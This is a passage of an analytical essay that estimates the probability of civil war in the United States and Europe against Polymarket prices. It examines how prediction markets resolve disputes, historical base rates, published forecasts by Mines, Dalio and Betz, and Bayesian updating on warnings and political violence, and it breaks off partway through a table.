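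Polymarket's disputes are similar but involve more money. In January 2026 US special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that killed 75 people. Quartz reported that Polymarket ruled the raid was not an invasion, because its contract required an offensive "intended to establish control" over territory. The contract's price fell below 5%. Traders had bet more than $10.5 million on invasion contracts.

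A contract can also resolve on a loose reading of its wording. In June the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement, and traders disputed whether it satisfied contracts on a "permanent" peace deal. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported that nine token holders controlled half the votes that would decide the dispute. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* reported that more than 99% of voting power had backed Yes while voting was still open.

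According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone can propose an outcome for a question by posting a bond, usually $750, and anyone else then has two hours to challenge it with an equal bond. If nobody does, the proposal becomes final. A challenge leads to a second proposal, and if that is also challenged, the question goes to a vote by holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA. They debate for one or two days, then vote over about two more days. Polymarket may clarify a question's rules during trading, and voters should consider these clarifications, but they cannot change the question's basic intent.

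Voters forfeit some of their stake if their side loses, so they have a reason to vote as they expect others to. Some also have money on the result. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial interest in the outcome.

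For a civil war question, the most worrying precedent may be a contract on whether the company Strategy would sell bitcoin by the end of May 2026. Strategy sold in time, but the sale became public only after the deadline. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* quotes a trader who complained that Polymarket had changed the rules and left the voters no choice. If fighting began in late December and journalists agreed to call it a civil war only in January, holders of Yes shares could face the same dispute.

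### Allowing for a wrong result

A share pays according to the official resolution, so its fair price depends on the chance of a mistake as well as the chance of a war. If p is the chance of a war that fits the question, m the chance that such a war wrongly resolves No, and f the chance of a wrong Yes when there is no such war:

chance of a Yes resolution = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) provides data for a rough estimate of f. It reports 558 disputes among 140,582 Polymarket events, or 0.4%. Politics accounted for a fifth of the disputes but, by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's figures, only about 4% of the markets, so perhaps 2% of political markets are disputed. The language model that agreed most often with UMA's final rulings did so in 232 of 259 cases. If UMA was wrong in the other 27, it decided about 10%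 of disputes wrongly, which puts f at about 0.2% for political markets.

0.2% is probably too high for f, because that count includes wrong results in both directions and some of the disagreements were surely model errors. But the count also misses mistakes that nobody challenged. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* discusses a baseball market that resolved wrongly and notes that the system relies on someone being available to dispute an incorrect proposal.

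With f at 0.2% and m at 10%, a 0.1% chance of war over the 294 days becomes a 0.29% chance of a Yes resolution, and Walter's 3.2% becomes 3.1%. Both results are still well below 8%.

A single f for the whole year is crude. In a quiet year nobody has much reason to risk $750 on proposing Yes, so f is close to zero. But f would rise sharply if army units exchanged fire for a day and some newspapers called it a civil war while others did not. Wen and colleagues found that language models could hardly predict disputes from the rules alone (the best was right 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing), and concluded that disputes come mainly from events rather than from unclear rules. A trader should therefore revise the allowance as events unfold.

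## Published odds of civil war in the West and how they were reached

Annual rates between 0.1% and 4% are far lower than the odds newspapers have quoted since 2017. Prominent people have put the chance of civil war in the United States at 35%, 60% and "more than 50 percent", and the chance of one somewhere in Europe at 87%. These figures cover different events and periods, and some of the people who gave them were thinking of something much milder than a war. Most came from personal judgement rather than a count of past cases.

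### A restaurant poll and a diplomat's reply

In March 2017 the military journalist Thomas Ricks asked readers of *Best Defense*, a *Foreign Policy* blog, how likely another American civil war was in the next 10 to 15 years. By civil war Ricks meant widespread political violence and efforts to reject the government's authority in certain places or areas of law. Ricks had already put the question to some "smart national security thinkers" over a meal. Their answers ran from 5% to 95%, and Ricks thought the consensus was about 35%.

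Business Insider's *No, America is not heading for a new civil war* objected that a group with answers from 5% to 95% has no consensus. Those answers are odds of 1 to 19 and 19 to 1, which differ by a factor of 361. People that far apart were probably answering different questions. The column also pointed out that the United States would have had a civil war by Ricks's definition from the late 1950s to the early 1970s, when riots broke out in major cities, Washington used troops to enforce integration in the South, and the FBI counted 2,500 bombings in 1971 and 1972 alone.

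Keith Mines, a diplomat who had worked in Afghanistan, El Salvador, Somalia and other countries at war, sent Ricks the best-known answer, which Afflictor reprints in *Everyone Is Mad About Something And Everyone Has A Gun*. Mines put the chance at about 60% if civil war is defined as large-scale violence that requires the National Guard.

That standard is easy to meet. Governors sent the Guard into Detroit in 1967, Los Angeles in 1992 and Baltimore in 2015. In 2020 more than twenty states used it during the unrest after a police officer killed George Floyd, so Mines's forecast arguably came true within four years. For an event this common, 60% over 10 to 15 years looks low if anything, but the figure is almost no help in estimating the chance of a war with 1,000 battle deaths.

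Mines gave five reasons: entrenched polarisation, divisive media, growing acceptance of violence, weakening institutions, and Republican leaders who went along with these trends. He had spent his career in countries where wars happened, and had seen similar conditions there before or during the wars. This is a judgement by resemblance, like the students' guesses about Tom W., and it has the same weakness, because Mines did not estimate how many countries had the same five problems and stayed at peace.

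Writers who repeated the numbers made them sound more authoritative. After the violence in Charlottesville, Wright (2017) wrote in the New Yorker article *Is America Headed for a New Civil War?* that Mines had "concluded" there was a 60% chance of civil war, and that the experts' "sobering consensus" was 35%. Wright did explain Mines's definition a paragraph later. Two days after the article, Boing Boing (2017) reported that Foreign Policy had asked experts for estimates and that the average was 35%, although Ricks had never published an average.

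Wright also contacted five historians of the American Civil War and quoted four of them. None of the four gave a percentage, and Eric Foner of Columbia University doubted that the country's divisions would lead to civil war.

Mines's 60% estimate would not have justified buying Yes on Polymarket at 8 cents, even for a trader who ignored how loosely Mines defined the event. Spread evenly over ten years, the 60% gives a 7% chance in 294 days, and over fifteen years it gives 5%.

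### Dalio's changing odds

Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, has publicly revised his odds several times. In *The Coming Great Conflict*, a 2024 essay for Time, he recalled giving "a type of civil war" about a one-in-three chance while writing a book in 2020. An interviewer in Next Big Idea Club's *Why Ray Dalio Thinks We May Be Headed for Civil War* quoted the book's figure as 30% in the next decade. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Dalio put the odds at 35% to 40%. In the Time essay, he put the risk of "some form of civil war" at "uncomfortably more than 50 percent" and was confident that the country would know within a year whether it had crossed the brink.

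Dalio's definition is even broader than Ricks's. According to The Hill's *Billionaire investor sees 1 in 3 chance of civil war*, he said a modern civil war need not involve people who "grab guns and start shooting" and could mean polarisation so strong that people move to different states. He wrote in Time that he would regard a clash between state governments and a weakened central government as a type of civil war "even if not violent". He was less pessimistic about a larger conflict, writing in *Ray Dalio Commentary* that the odds were still against a "big civil or international war".

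Dalio's estimates come from his theory that countries go through a cycle of six stages, typically about once in a lifetime. In Stage 5, a country has bad finances and intense internal conflict, and in Stage 6 it has a civil war or revolution. He studied more than 50 civil wars and revolutions, wrote up the 29 he considered most significant, and concluded that the most reliable warning sign is a bankrupt government combined with large gaps in wealth.

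Dalio started from wars and revolutions, so his study can show how often the warning sign came before them, but not how often war followed the sign. To make a forecast, he would also need to count the countries that had ruined finances and large wealth gaps but no war. He mentions two possible cases, the United States and Britain in the 1930s, where populism and hard times brought what he calls nonviolent revolutionary changes.

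Suppose the sign came before every civil war and also appeared in a tenth of peaceful country-years. Its likelihood ratio would be 10, and by Bayes' rule it would raise the rich democracies' annual risk from 0.12% to about 1.2%. To raise the risk to 50%, the sign would have to appear in only about one peaceful country-year in 830. Large debts and wealth gaps are much more common than that, and income inequality had no clear effect in Fearon and Laitin's model.

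Ray Dalio's warnings of civil war are hard to score. In February 2022, *Hedge fund billionaire Ray Dalio warns the 2024 elections will lead to civil war* (Goodkind, 2022) reported on a LinkedIn post in which he blamed deficits, inflation, inequality and partisanship for the risk. In 2024 he warned of large-scale conflict if one side rejected the election result. Kamala Harris conceded the day after the vote, so that warning was never tested.

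The year Ray Dalio allowed in Time for his 2024 forecast ended in 2025. That October he described "a civil war of some sort which is developing", according to Fortune (2025). In January 2026, after federal agents had killed people in Minneapolis, Angelo (2026), in *Ray Dalio says the U.S. is a 'tinderbox' after the Minneapolis shooting*, reported Dalio's warning that President Trump could push the country "over the brink into a more clear civil war". Dalio evidently thought the country had not yet clearly crossed the brink. That counts only slightly against his 2024 forecast, because events given a 55% chance should fail to happen 45% of the time.

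Dalio's most recent warnings gave no percentage for civil war. IANS's *US entering 'particularly risky period' amid rising debt, deficits* (2026) reported in June that he again thought the US was "on the brink" and that the period between the 2026 and 2028 elections was particularly risky. This warning was mainly about government debt.

### Betz's calculation

In *Civil War Comes to the West, Part II* (2025), David Betz of King's College London starts from Walter's figure of 4% a year for countries with the conditions for civil war and calculates an 18.5% chance over five years. Assuming that at least ten European countries face this danger, he puts the chance of a war in at least one of them at 87%, or 95% for fifteen countries. He then gives a war, "arbitrarily but plausibly", a 50% chance of spreading, and concludes that the chance of a war that spreads to all the others is about 60%,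 or 72% with fifteen countries.

The first two steps are correct, given the assumptions, since the chance that all ten countries stay peaceful for five years is 0.96^50, or 13%. The last step is wrong because an 87% chance of a war and a 50% chance that it spreads multiply to 43.5%, not 60%. With fifteen countries the answer is about 48%, not 72%.

Betz may have meant that each country's war has its own 50% chance of spreading to the rest. That would give 62% for ten countries and 77% for fifteen, which is close to his first figure but not his second. "Half and half" is also an odd estimate for a war spreading to every other country on the list. With ten countries, if the war had an independent 50% chance of spreading to each of the other nine, the chance of it spreading to all nine would be 1 in 512.

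The assumptions affect the answer much more than this slip does. The table gives the chance of at least one civil war in five years at four annual rates.

| Annual rate for each country | One country | Ten countries | Fifteen | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, Walter's figure | 18.5% | 87% | 95% | 98% |
| 2%, Betz's concession | 9.6% | 64% | 78% | 87% |
| 0.3%, rich democracies if conditions have changed | 1.5% | 14% | 20% | 26% |
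| 0.1%, rich democracies since 1945 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 7.2% | 9.5% |

Betz concedes that the situation may be only half as bad as he argues, which would make the rate 2%, but adds that his estimate may instead be too low. Halving the rate lowers the ten-country figure only from 87% to 64%. At a rate of 0.1%, the same calculation gives about 5%.

#### Whether the 4% applies

Walter's 4% is for partial democracies whose politics has split into identity-based factions. Betz gives no regime scores for his countries, and Hungary under Viktor Orbán is perhaps the only one that most indexes would put near the middle of the scale from autocracy to democracy. Marshall and Cole's list of factional periods in established democracies includes Belgium and the United Kingdom, but Walter's figure requires a country to be a partial democracy as well as factional.

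An earlier essay, *Civil War Comes to the West* (Betz, 2023), argues for including the others. Betz accepts the usual finding that rich and stable states do not have civil wars, but argues that Western countries are losing the wealth, trust and cohesion that protected them. He gives most weight to what Walter calls "downgrading", a dominant group's belief that it is losing its status. Betz claims that white majorities increasingly feel this way because Western politics accepts ethnic pride in every group but theirs. He also argues that a large majority can organise a revolt more easily than many small groups, and calls civil conflict in the West "practically inevitable".

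Loss of status may well raise the risk. Unionists in Northern Ireland feared it in the late 1960s, and thirty years of violence followed. But white southerners in the United States lost their legal supremacy in the same decade without starting a war. The 4% does not measure the effect of losing status, which would require a list of groups that lost it, including those that never fought. Fearon and Laitin found that ethnic diversity had no clear effect once they allowed for income, which also counts against Betz's claim on one podcast that multiculturalism was "like 90%" of the cause.

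His point that old conditions may not last is stronger, and it is also the reason for raising the rich democracies' rate to 0.3% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one civil war among ten countries over five years is 14%. That is high enough to worry a European government, but it is about a sixth of Betz's figure.

#### How he chose the countries

A country qualifies for Betz's list if a "credible" politician or academic there has recently warned of violent conflict. He says his appendix gives fifteen examples, but the table has twenty countries. Only five entries use "civil war", and one of those is a German warning of "civil war-like conditions". Most of the rest mention "civil conflict", and the British and Slovak entries mention "civil unrest". The Slovak warning, from the economist Ľudovít Ódor, was partly about anti-immigrant sentiment and populist rhetoric. With five countries,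 the 4% rate gives a probability of 64% rather than 87%.

Most of the people in the table lead or have led parties that campaign against immigration. John Merrick, in The Ideas Letter's *All Betz Are Off*, identifies several of them, including Éric Zemmour, whom a French court convicted in 2018 of inciting religious hatred, and Filip Dewinter, who told a London rally that "we have to get rid of Islam". Their warnings may be sincere, but they also win votes. Nearly every European democracy has such a politician, so the rule would admit nearly all of them, whatever their risk. The warnings would be useful evidence only if they were much more common before civil wars than at other times.

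#### Whether the countries are independent

Multiplying ten countries' chances of peace assumes that their risks are independent. But Betz also says that the same causes are at work throughout the West. If so, wars should tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one is lower than the multiplication gives. In the extreme case, where either all ten countries have a war or none does, the chance is 18.5%, the same as for a single country.

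Doubt about the rate also affects all the countries at once. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that Betz's 4% is right, and a nine-in-ten chance that the rate is 0.1%, should put the chance of war in at least one of ten countries at about 13% (a tenth of 87% plus nine-tenths of 4.9%). Nearly two-thirds of this comes from the small chance that Betz is right, so his argument deserves attention even from people who think it is probably wrong.

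#### What kind of war

Betz has a large civil war in mind. He calculates that violence as intense as Northern Ireland's worst year would kill about 23,300 people a year across Britain, and he treats this as close to a best case. Walter's 4% covers wars with as few as 1,000 deaths, so the rate for a war of the size Betz describes should be lower. Someone who accepted Betz's figures should be eager to bet against Caplan, who pays out if western Europe has a large civil war by the end of 2045. At 4% a year in ten countries, the chance of a war by then is over 99%, while Metaculus forecasters implied a chance of about 14%.

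A sympathetic writer in City Journal, the magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute, repeated Betz's 87% but thought he seemed to be describing widespread civil unrest, and that his "civil war" might be "more figurative than literal". If Betz meant unrest, his figure might be reasonable, but Walter's rate, which is for wars, would be irrelevant.

### The critics

Merrick objects mainly to Betz's view of politics. He says Betz treats ethnic groups as natural rivals, which makes conflict seem to happen on its own and leaves immigration policy as the only way to prevent it. Merrick argues that this can make the prediction self-fulfilling, and that a professor's title has given respectability to ideas once confined to the far right. The essays were obscure until Betz appeared on a popular podcast in February 2025, after which other podcasts and several newspapers discussed them.

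Betz anticipated part of this objection. He wrote in 2023 that people who expect a war may act in ways that hasten it, but he did not consider this a good reason to keep quiet. Such an effect would, if anything, make his estimate more accurate once enough people believed it.

*Is the United States Headed Toward a Civil War?* (2025) is the most direct rebuttal of the American predictions. Benjamin Jensen and Joseph Young wrote it for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, after the assassination of Charlie Kirk, and they answer "no". They use the scholarly definition of civil war and much the same causes as Fearon and Laitin: poverty, weak government, rough terrain and resources that rebels can seize. The United States has a strong economy and a capable army, and no group is trying to secede. They think a war would probably require years of organised fighting,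 a major split in the military, and either economic collapse or a large authoritarian consolidation of power.

Jensen and Young also compare the present with the early twentieth century, when an anarchist killed President McKinley, a bomb on Wall Street killed 38 people and the Ku Klux Klan revived. That period never came close to civil war. They expect cycles of violence by lone attackers, amplified by social media.

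Their case against taking Dalio's or Mines's odds literally is strong, and it fits the low rate for rich democracies. It is weaker on polarisation, which they say most research does not treat as a main cause. Fearon and Laitin's work supports them on this, but the Task Force found that factionalism in a partial democracy was among the strongest predictors of war. The Center for Systemic Peace would say that the consolidation of power they mention has already begun.

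They call the risk in 2025 "negligible" without giving a number. Less than four months of the year remained when Kirk died on 10 September, and even at Walter's 4% a year, the chance over that period is only about 1.2%. Their claim about 2025 could therefore be true even if the United States belongs in Walter's high-risk group.

### What the public expects

Jensen and Young cite a 2023 national survey in which 5.7% of Americans strongly or very strongly agreed that "there will be a civil war here in the next few years", and 3.8% agreed as strongly that the country needed one "to set things right". The two groups may overlap. The 2024 results were similar. The 5.7% excludes people who agreed less strongly, so the share who expected war to some degree is probably higher.

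The survey's 5.7% is the share of people who hold a belief, while a market price of 8 cents is supposed to be a probability, so the similar numbers don't mean that the public and the traders roughly agree. If 6% of people were certain of a war and the rest were certain there would be none, the survey figure would be about 6%. It would be zero if everyone thought there was a 30% chance and nobody agreed strongly.

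*About the coming civil war (our third)* (2019), a blog post by Fabius Maximus, cites an earlier Battleground poll from Georgetown University in which voters put the country two-thirds of the way to the "edge of a civil war". This result is even easier to misread, because it is a position on a scale, not a 67% chance, and the far end of the scale is only the edge of a war. In the same poll, 87% wanted political leaders to seek compromise, but 84% were tired of leaders compromising their values. Answers like these are probably better evidence of how people feel about politics than of what they think will happen.

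Public expectation could still be useful evidence if it was usually higher before civil wars than in other troubled periods. Testing this would require similar surveys from many countries, including some that had no civil war afterward, but few of the countries where civil wars began had regular polling.

### From a warning to a forecast

A forecast that others can check needs a defined event, a deadline and a probability. The table compares the main claims, with each probability converted to a yearly rate where possible.

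| Claim | Event | Deadline | Probability | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricks's dinner companions | Widespread political violence and rejection of authority | 2027 to 2032 | 35% | 2.8% to 4.2% |
| Mines | Large-scale violence that requires the National Guard | 2027 to 2032 | 60% | 5.9% to 8.8% |
| Dalio's book | A type of civil war, possibly non-violent | About ten years | 30% | 3.5% |
| Dalio in Time | The same | About a year | Over 50% | Over 50% |
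| Betz | Civil war in at least one of ten European countries | Spring 2030 | 87% | 4% per country |
| CSIS | At least 1,000 battle deaths, with an organised opposition | End of 2025 | "Negligible" | Not stated |

Three of the yearly rates are close to 4%, but they do not independently confirm Walter's figure, because Betz took his rate from Walter, and Ricks and Dalio were describing milder events. A 4% yearly risk of widespread unrest implies a much lower risk of war.

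Forecasters also need a track record. Dalio's is in finance, where he says he anticipated and profited from the 2008 crisis, but skill at predicting markets may not carry over to predicting wars. Mines and Betz have each made essentially one forecast about civil war, which is not enough to judge their calibration. They could build a record faster by forecasting smaller, more frequent outcomes, such as each country's annual deaths from political violence. Someone who repeatedly forecast ten times too many deaths would probably also be overestimating the chance of war.

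Betz's claim is the easiest to test because it covers so many countries. He wrote in summer 2023 that the conditions for civil war were already present across the West, and by December 2026 none of the countries in his table had had one. The chance of ten countries all avoiding civil war for that long would be about 25% if each had a 4% risk per year and 97% if each had a 0.1% risk, so the evidence so far favours the lower rate by a factor of about four. If none has a civil war by spring 2030, the factor will be about fifteen.

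## How far a warning or a violent event should move the estimate

Under Bayes' rule, how much a public figure's warning of civil war should change a forecaster's estimate depends on how much more often such warnings appear before civil wars than in years when no war follows. A forecaster who puts the annual risk in the United States at 0.2%, a little above the 0.12% for rich democracies, would need a likelihood ratio of about 21 to reach Walter's 4%, since the odds would rise from 1:499 to 1:24.

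### What warnings and killings are worth

Even if a warning came before every civil war, its likelihood ratio could not exceed 1 divided by the share of peaceful years that also had one. A ratio of 21 is possible only if warnings appear in at most one peaceful year in 21. Prominent warnings appeared in the United States in at least six of the ten years from 2017 to 2026: from Ricks and Mines in 2017, from newspapers before the 2020 election, from Walter in 2022, and from Dalio in 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026. No war had followed by December 2026. On that record the ratio is at most about 1.7, which would raise an estimate of 0.2% to about 0.33%.

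Warnings may have been common since 2017 because the danger has been higher. A comparison going back to 1946 would probably make them look more informative. If only a fifth of peaceful years since 1946 had a prominent warning, the ratio could be as high as 5 and the estimate could reach 1%. But a forecaster who has already raised the estimate for factional politics would then be counting polarisation twice, because most of the warnings are about polarisation.

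Several warnings together should move the estimate less than their number suggests. Five pieces of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would multiply the odds by 32 and raise an estimate of 0.2% to 6%, but only if each would have appeared regardless of the others. A warning that only repeats an earlier one has a ratio of 1 and should leave the estimate unchanged. Betz, for example, took his rate from Walter, and journalists repeated Mines's 60% to one another.

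Shocking violence is rarer than warnings, so it can justify a larger change in the estimate. In at least ten of the 80 years from 1946 to 2025, or one year in eight, attackers in the United States killed or wounded a nationally known political figure. The victims include five congressmen shot in the House of Representatives in 1954, John and Robert Kennedy, Martin Luther King, Ronald Reagan, Donald Trump in 2024 and Charlie Kirk in 2025. If every civil war had such an attack in the year before, the ratio would be at most 8, and the estimate could rise from 0.2% to as much as 1.6%. If only a third did, the ratio would be about 2.7 and the estimate would be 0.5%.

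A forecaster's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold after the coming year's news. This gives a test for whether a planned reaction is too strong. If a forecaster expects such an attack once every eight years and would move to 4% after any one of them, today's estimate should be at least 0.5% (4% divided by 8), even if it would fall to zero in all the other years. An estimate of 0.2% today is therefore inconsistent with a plan to move to 4%.

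The rise in the estimate should also fade if no retaliation follows. Suppose organised retaliation would appear within a month 80% of the time if a killing were going to lead to war, and 10% of the time otherwise. A month without retaliation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or 0.22, which lowers the 0.5% estimate to about 0.1%.

### Musk and the British market

On 4 August 2024 Elon Musk replied to a video of riots in England by writing on X that "civil war is inevitable". Wickham (2024), in *British PM calls out Elon Musk over his claim*, reported that the riots followed the murder of three girls and false stories about who had killed them, and that rioters had attacked at least two hotels housing immigrants. The prime minister's spokesman said there was "no justification" for Musk's comment.

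Users of X can attach corrections to posts, and by the next evening someone had written one for Musk's post. The note, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), called civil war "very unlikely" and cited a play-money question on Manifold, which then stood at 1%.

Polymarket ran a market on whether the United Kingdom would enter a civil war by the end of 2024. According to Struct, 765 traders exchanged about $319,000 on it, more than twice the volume that the 2026 question about the United States had drawn by June 2026. This volume is poor evidence that traders feared a civil war. One of the last trades matched $130 of No shares, bought at 99.9 cents each, with 13 cents' worth of Yes, and trades like this can add up to a lot of volume even if hardly anyone expects a war. Struct shows Yes at 0.1 to 0.3 cents in the final trades but gives no price history, so the peak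 price is unknown.

Manifold's 1% was the cautious estimate in this episode, but it was still high. At the rich democracies' rate of 0.12% a year, the chance of a British civil war in the last five months of 2024 was about 0.05%. If the Manifold question also ran to the end of the year, its traders were giving the riots and everything else they knew a combined likelihood ratio of about 20.

Musk's post should hardly have moved the estimate. Green (2024), a legal commentator, noted three days later that Musk had "again" called civil war inevitable, and a warning that one person keeps repeating is almost by definition common in peaceful years. Musk also set no deadline. Green allowed that most political systems break down after a century or two, so there might be a war if Musk waited long enough, but suspected that Musk did not mean this. Green thought that people who call civil war inevitable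 often mean they want one.

Green's positive argument, which is more useful to a forecaster, is that civil war becomes a danger only when a state fails both to settle disputes and to enforce order. The riots showed that some people had given up on the state's way of settling disputes. They would have been strong evidence of that danger only if the police, courts and army had also been unable or unwilling to act, but rioters were being prosecuted.

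Kissane (2024), in *Taking warnings of civil war seriously*, accepted that Musk may have been flippant but pointed out that journalists and academics in several established democracies had raised similar concerns. He also questioned whether liberal democracies have found a way to keep internal conflict down. This is a reason to doubt the base rate regardless of Musk's post, and forecasters can allow for it by using 0.3% a year instead of 0.12%.

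### The Kirk killing and the American market

Reports that a gunman had shot Charlie Kirk emerged at about 2:20 p.m. Eastern time on 10 September 2025. Kalshi closed its questions about Kirk and refunded later trades, according to Next Event Horizon's *Polymarket Launches Market On US Civil War*. Polymarket instead listed a new question, "US civil war in 2025?", at about 5:15 p.m. *Dear Polymarket* (Edelstein, 2025) urged the company to remove the question because it might encourage another killing. It also reported that Yes opened at 4.5 cents, fell at once to 2.1, and stood at about 3.8 some 20 hours later.

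The price was higher than that at some point, reaching at least 5.7 cents. Accrue's *US civil war in 2025?* lists a trader who holds 175.439 Yes shares at 5.7 cents, exactly what $10 buys at that price. A $10 order is weak evidence that many traders agreed. Struct reports 706 traders and $314,000 of volume over the life of the market, with the last trades at 0.1 to 0.2 cents.

These prices were very high for a question with less than four months to run.

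| Price of Yes | Implied annual rate | Ratio needed from 0.12% a year | Ratio needed from 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 cents | 7% | about 60 | 1.7 |
| 3.8 cents | 12% | about 110 | 3.2 |
| 4.5 cents | 14% | about 130 | 3.8 |

A trader who accepted Walter's 4% for the United States could justify a price of 3.8 cents by giving the killing a likelihood ratio of about 3, which is not absurd. One American year in eight has an attack of this kind, so the ratio cannot be above 8. That is too low to justify any of the three prices for a trader who started from the record of rich democracies.

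Polymarket had no price for a civil war in 2025 before Kirk was killed, so its later price of 4.5% does not show whether the killing raised the estimate. Manifold's play-money market, *The chances of US civil war this year?*, stood at 5% and later at 6% before the killing, which was higher than Polymarket's real-money price after it. The Manifold market had 17 traders and a loose definition that required "significant casualties" without giving a number.

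The early price swings on Polymarket look more like the result of thin trading in a new market than of traders changing their minds. Traders had exchanged under $40,000 when Next Event Horizon recorded the price at 4%, and in a market that small the opening price mostly reflects the first offers posted. The persistently high price is harder to explain. The price of 8 cents on the successor question in March 2026 implied 9.8% a year, which is within the range of implied rates from the day after the killing. If fear after Kirk's death had raised the price, the implied rate should have fallen as months passed without retaliation. Traders seem to have overpriced civil war before the killing, just after it and half a year later, and part of the explanation may be how traders price unlikely events and bets that tie up money for months.

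Markets that were already open when an event happened are better for measuring reactions to it. After a gunman grazed Donald Trump's ear in July 2024, Trump's chance of winning the election on Polymarket rose to 72% (Rowe, 2024, *Trump victory odds on crypto markets jump to 72% post-shooting*). After a second attempt nine weeks later, in September, the price dipped slightly, and Trump trailed Kamala Harris by 49 to 50 (CoinDesk, 2024). Traders may have been right both times, because Trump's opponent had changed and the second attempt wounded no one. Either way, "an assassination attempt" is too broad a category to have one likelihood ratio.

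A false rumour in 2025 was a clearer case of overreaction. Over a holiday weekend, people online took Trump's swollen ankles and bruised hands, together with road closures near a military hospital, as signs that he was dead. White, who writes the newsletter *Citation Needed*, found that Polymarket's price for Trump being the first leader out of power that year rose from about 5% to 8.6%. A Kalshi question on whether Vice President Vance would leave that office, as he would on becoming president, went from around 6% to above 15%. The same rumour therefore multiplied the odds by about 1.8 in one market and 2.8 in the other, and the differences between the questions don't easily explain the gap.

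### How people react to weak and strong evidence

Economists and psychologists have often found that people overreact to news, and have often found that they underreact. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that the strength of the evidence explains much of the difference. People usually know whether news should raise or lower their estimate but are unsure by how much, so they make a moderate adjustment, which is too large for weak news and too small for strong news.

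One experiment used two decks of cards, a green one with more spades than diamonds and a purple one with more diamonds than spades. Each of 500 people saw one card from an unknown deck and estimated the probability that the deck was green. When the decks were very lopsided, people adjusted their estimates too little, as in most earlier experiments. When the more common suit made up less than three-fifths of each deck (a likelihood ratio below 1.5), they adjusted too much. They treated the weakest evidence as about twice as informative as it was. The pattern held in a second experiment that varied the starting probability between a quarter and a half.

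Another 500 people, all basketball fans, estimated a team's chance of winning as a hypothetical game went on. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which matter little to the result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth.

Testing real markets is harder, because nobody knows the correct probability at each moment. Augenblick and colleagues got around this by using a property of any sensible series of forecasts. The uncertainty in a forecast p can be measured as p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. Averaged over many questions, the sum of the squared changes in a forecast should equal the fall in its uncertainty. If forecasts move more than that, people are overreacting. In about 260,000 sporting events and some 20 years of stock-index options, prices moved too much long before the result was known. In the options market, they moved too little in the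 last two weeks.

The test cannot show whether the Kirk market overreacted. A contract that opens at 4.5% and ends at zero moves by only 0.002 on this measure (0.045 squared), while its uncertainty falls by 0.043. The two figures match only when averaged over many such contracts, because the few that end in Yes move far more. A forecaster would need hundreds of questions about unlikely political disasters to run the test.

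Other research also suggests that questions like these invite overreaction:

- Participants in an experiment by Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, reacted too little to information when judging a present state of affairs. They reacted too much to the same information when forecasting what would happen next.
- Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, note that overreaction in forecasts is greater at longer horizons.
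- A model by Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, predicts overreaction when the situation is complex and the signals are noisy.

A civil war contract is a forecast, usually months from its deadline, about a complicated subject with very noisy news.

When the starting estimate is 0.2%, overreacting to one weak signal does little harm, but the error adds up over many signals. A piece of news with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 should raise the estimate to 0.22%, and counting it twice raises it to 0.24%. Twenty independent pieces of news of that strength have a combined ratio of 6.7 and should raise the estimate to 1.3%. Counting each one twice gives a ratio of 45 and an estimate of about 8%, the price on Polymarket in March. Even 1.3% would be too high for twenty news stories about polarisation, because they are not independent.

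The best evidence on how good forecasters revise their estimates comes from a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 participants who answered 481 questions about world politics, typically open for about three months. The average participant made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points when revising. The tournament's "superforecasters", the top 2% in each season, made about five and moved by 11 points. People who made small, frequent changes were about half a standard deviation more accurate than average, while those who made large, infrequent changes were about half a standard deviation less accurate.

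Atanasov and colleagues recalculated every participant's score as if each change had been larger or smaller, and found that changes 20% to 30% larger would have made the final forecasts 0.3% more accurate. The people who made small changes did better mainly because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction, so their success is not a reason to move less. The people who updated often began no better than the rest but improved as the deadline approached. Scientific American describes a related experiment in which researchers randomly gave about half of the participants an hour of training. Those participants then made smaller, more frequent changes and more accurate forecasts. The training included finding comparison cases and calculating base rates, but nobody had told them to change their minds in small steps.

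Changes to the forecast of a very unlikely event should be measured by how much they multiply the odds, not in percentage points. An 11-point change is modest for a forecast of 40%, but raising a 0.2% forecast by 11 points would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 60. A civil war forecaster who wants to imitate the tournament's best performers should expect most weeks' news to barely change the odds.

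### Signs that deserve a large change

A sign with a very high ratio must be very rare in peaceful years. Three candidates are a split in the armed forces, an armed group that holds territory, and a rival government that people obey. Jensen and Young of CSIS list a major military split among their conditions for an American civil war. All three signs follow from Green's argument, because each shows that the state has lost some of its power to enforce order.

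Army splits are the easiest warning sign to count. In about 2,000 country-years of rich democracy since 1945, officers have clearly used troops against their own elected government without a civil war at home only twice. French generals seized Algiers in April 1961, and Spanish officers stormed parliament in February 1981, when Spain was barely an established democracy. Such splits therefore occurred in about one peaceful year in 1,000. If half of all civil wars had a split like this beforehand, the likelihood ratio would be 0.5 / 0.001, or 500.

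| Evidence | Share of peaceful years | Assumed share of civil wars with it beforehand | Ratio | 0.2% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent warning | 6 in 10 | All | 1.7 | 0.33% |
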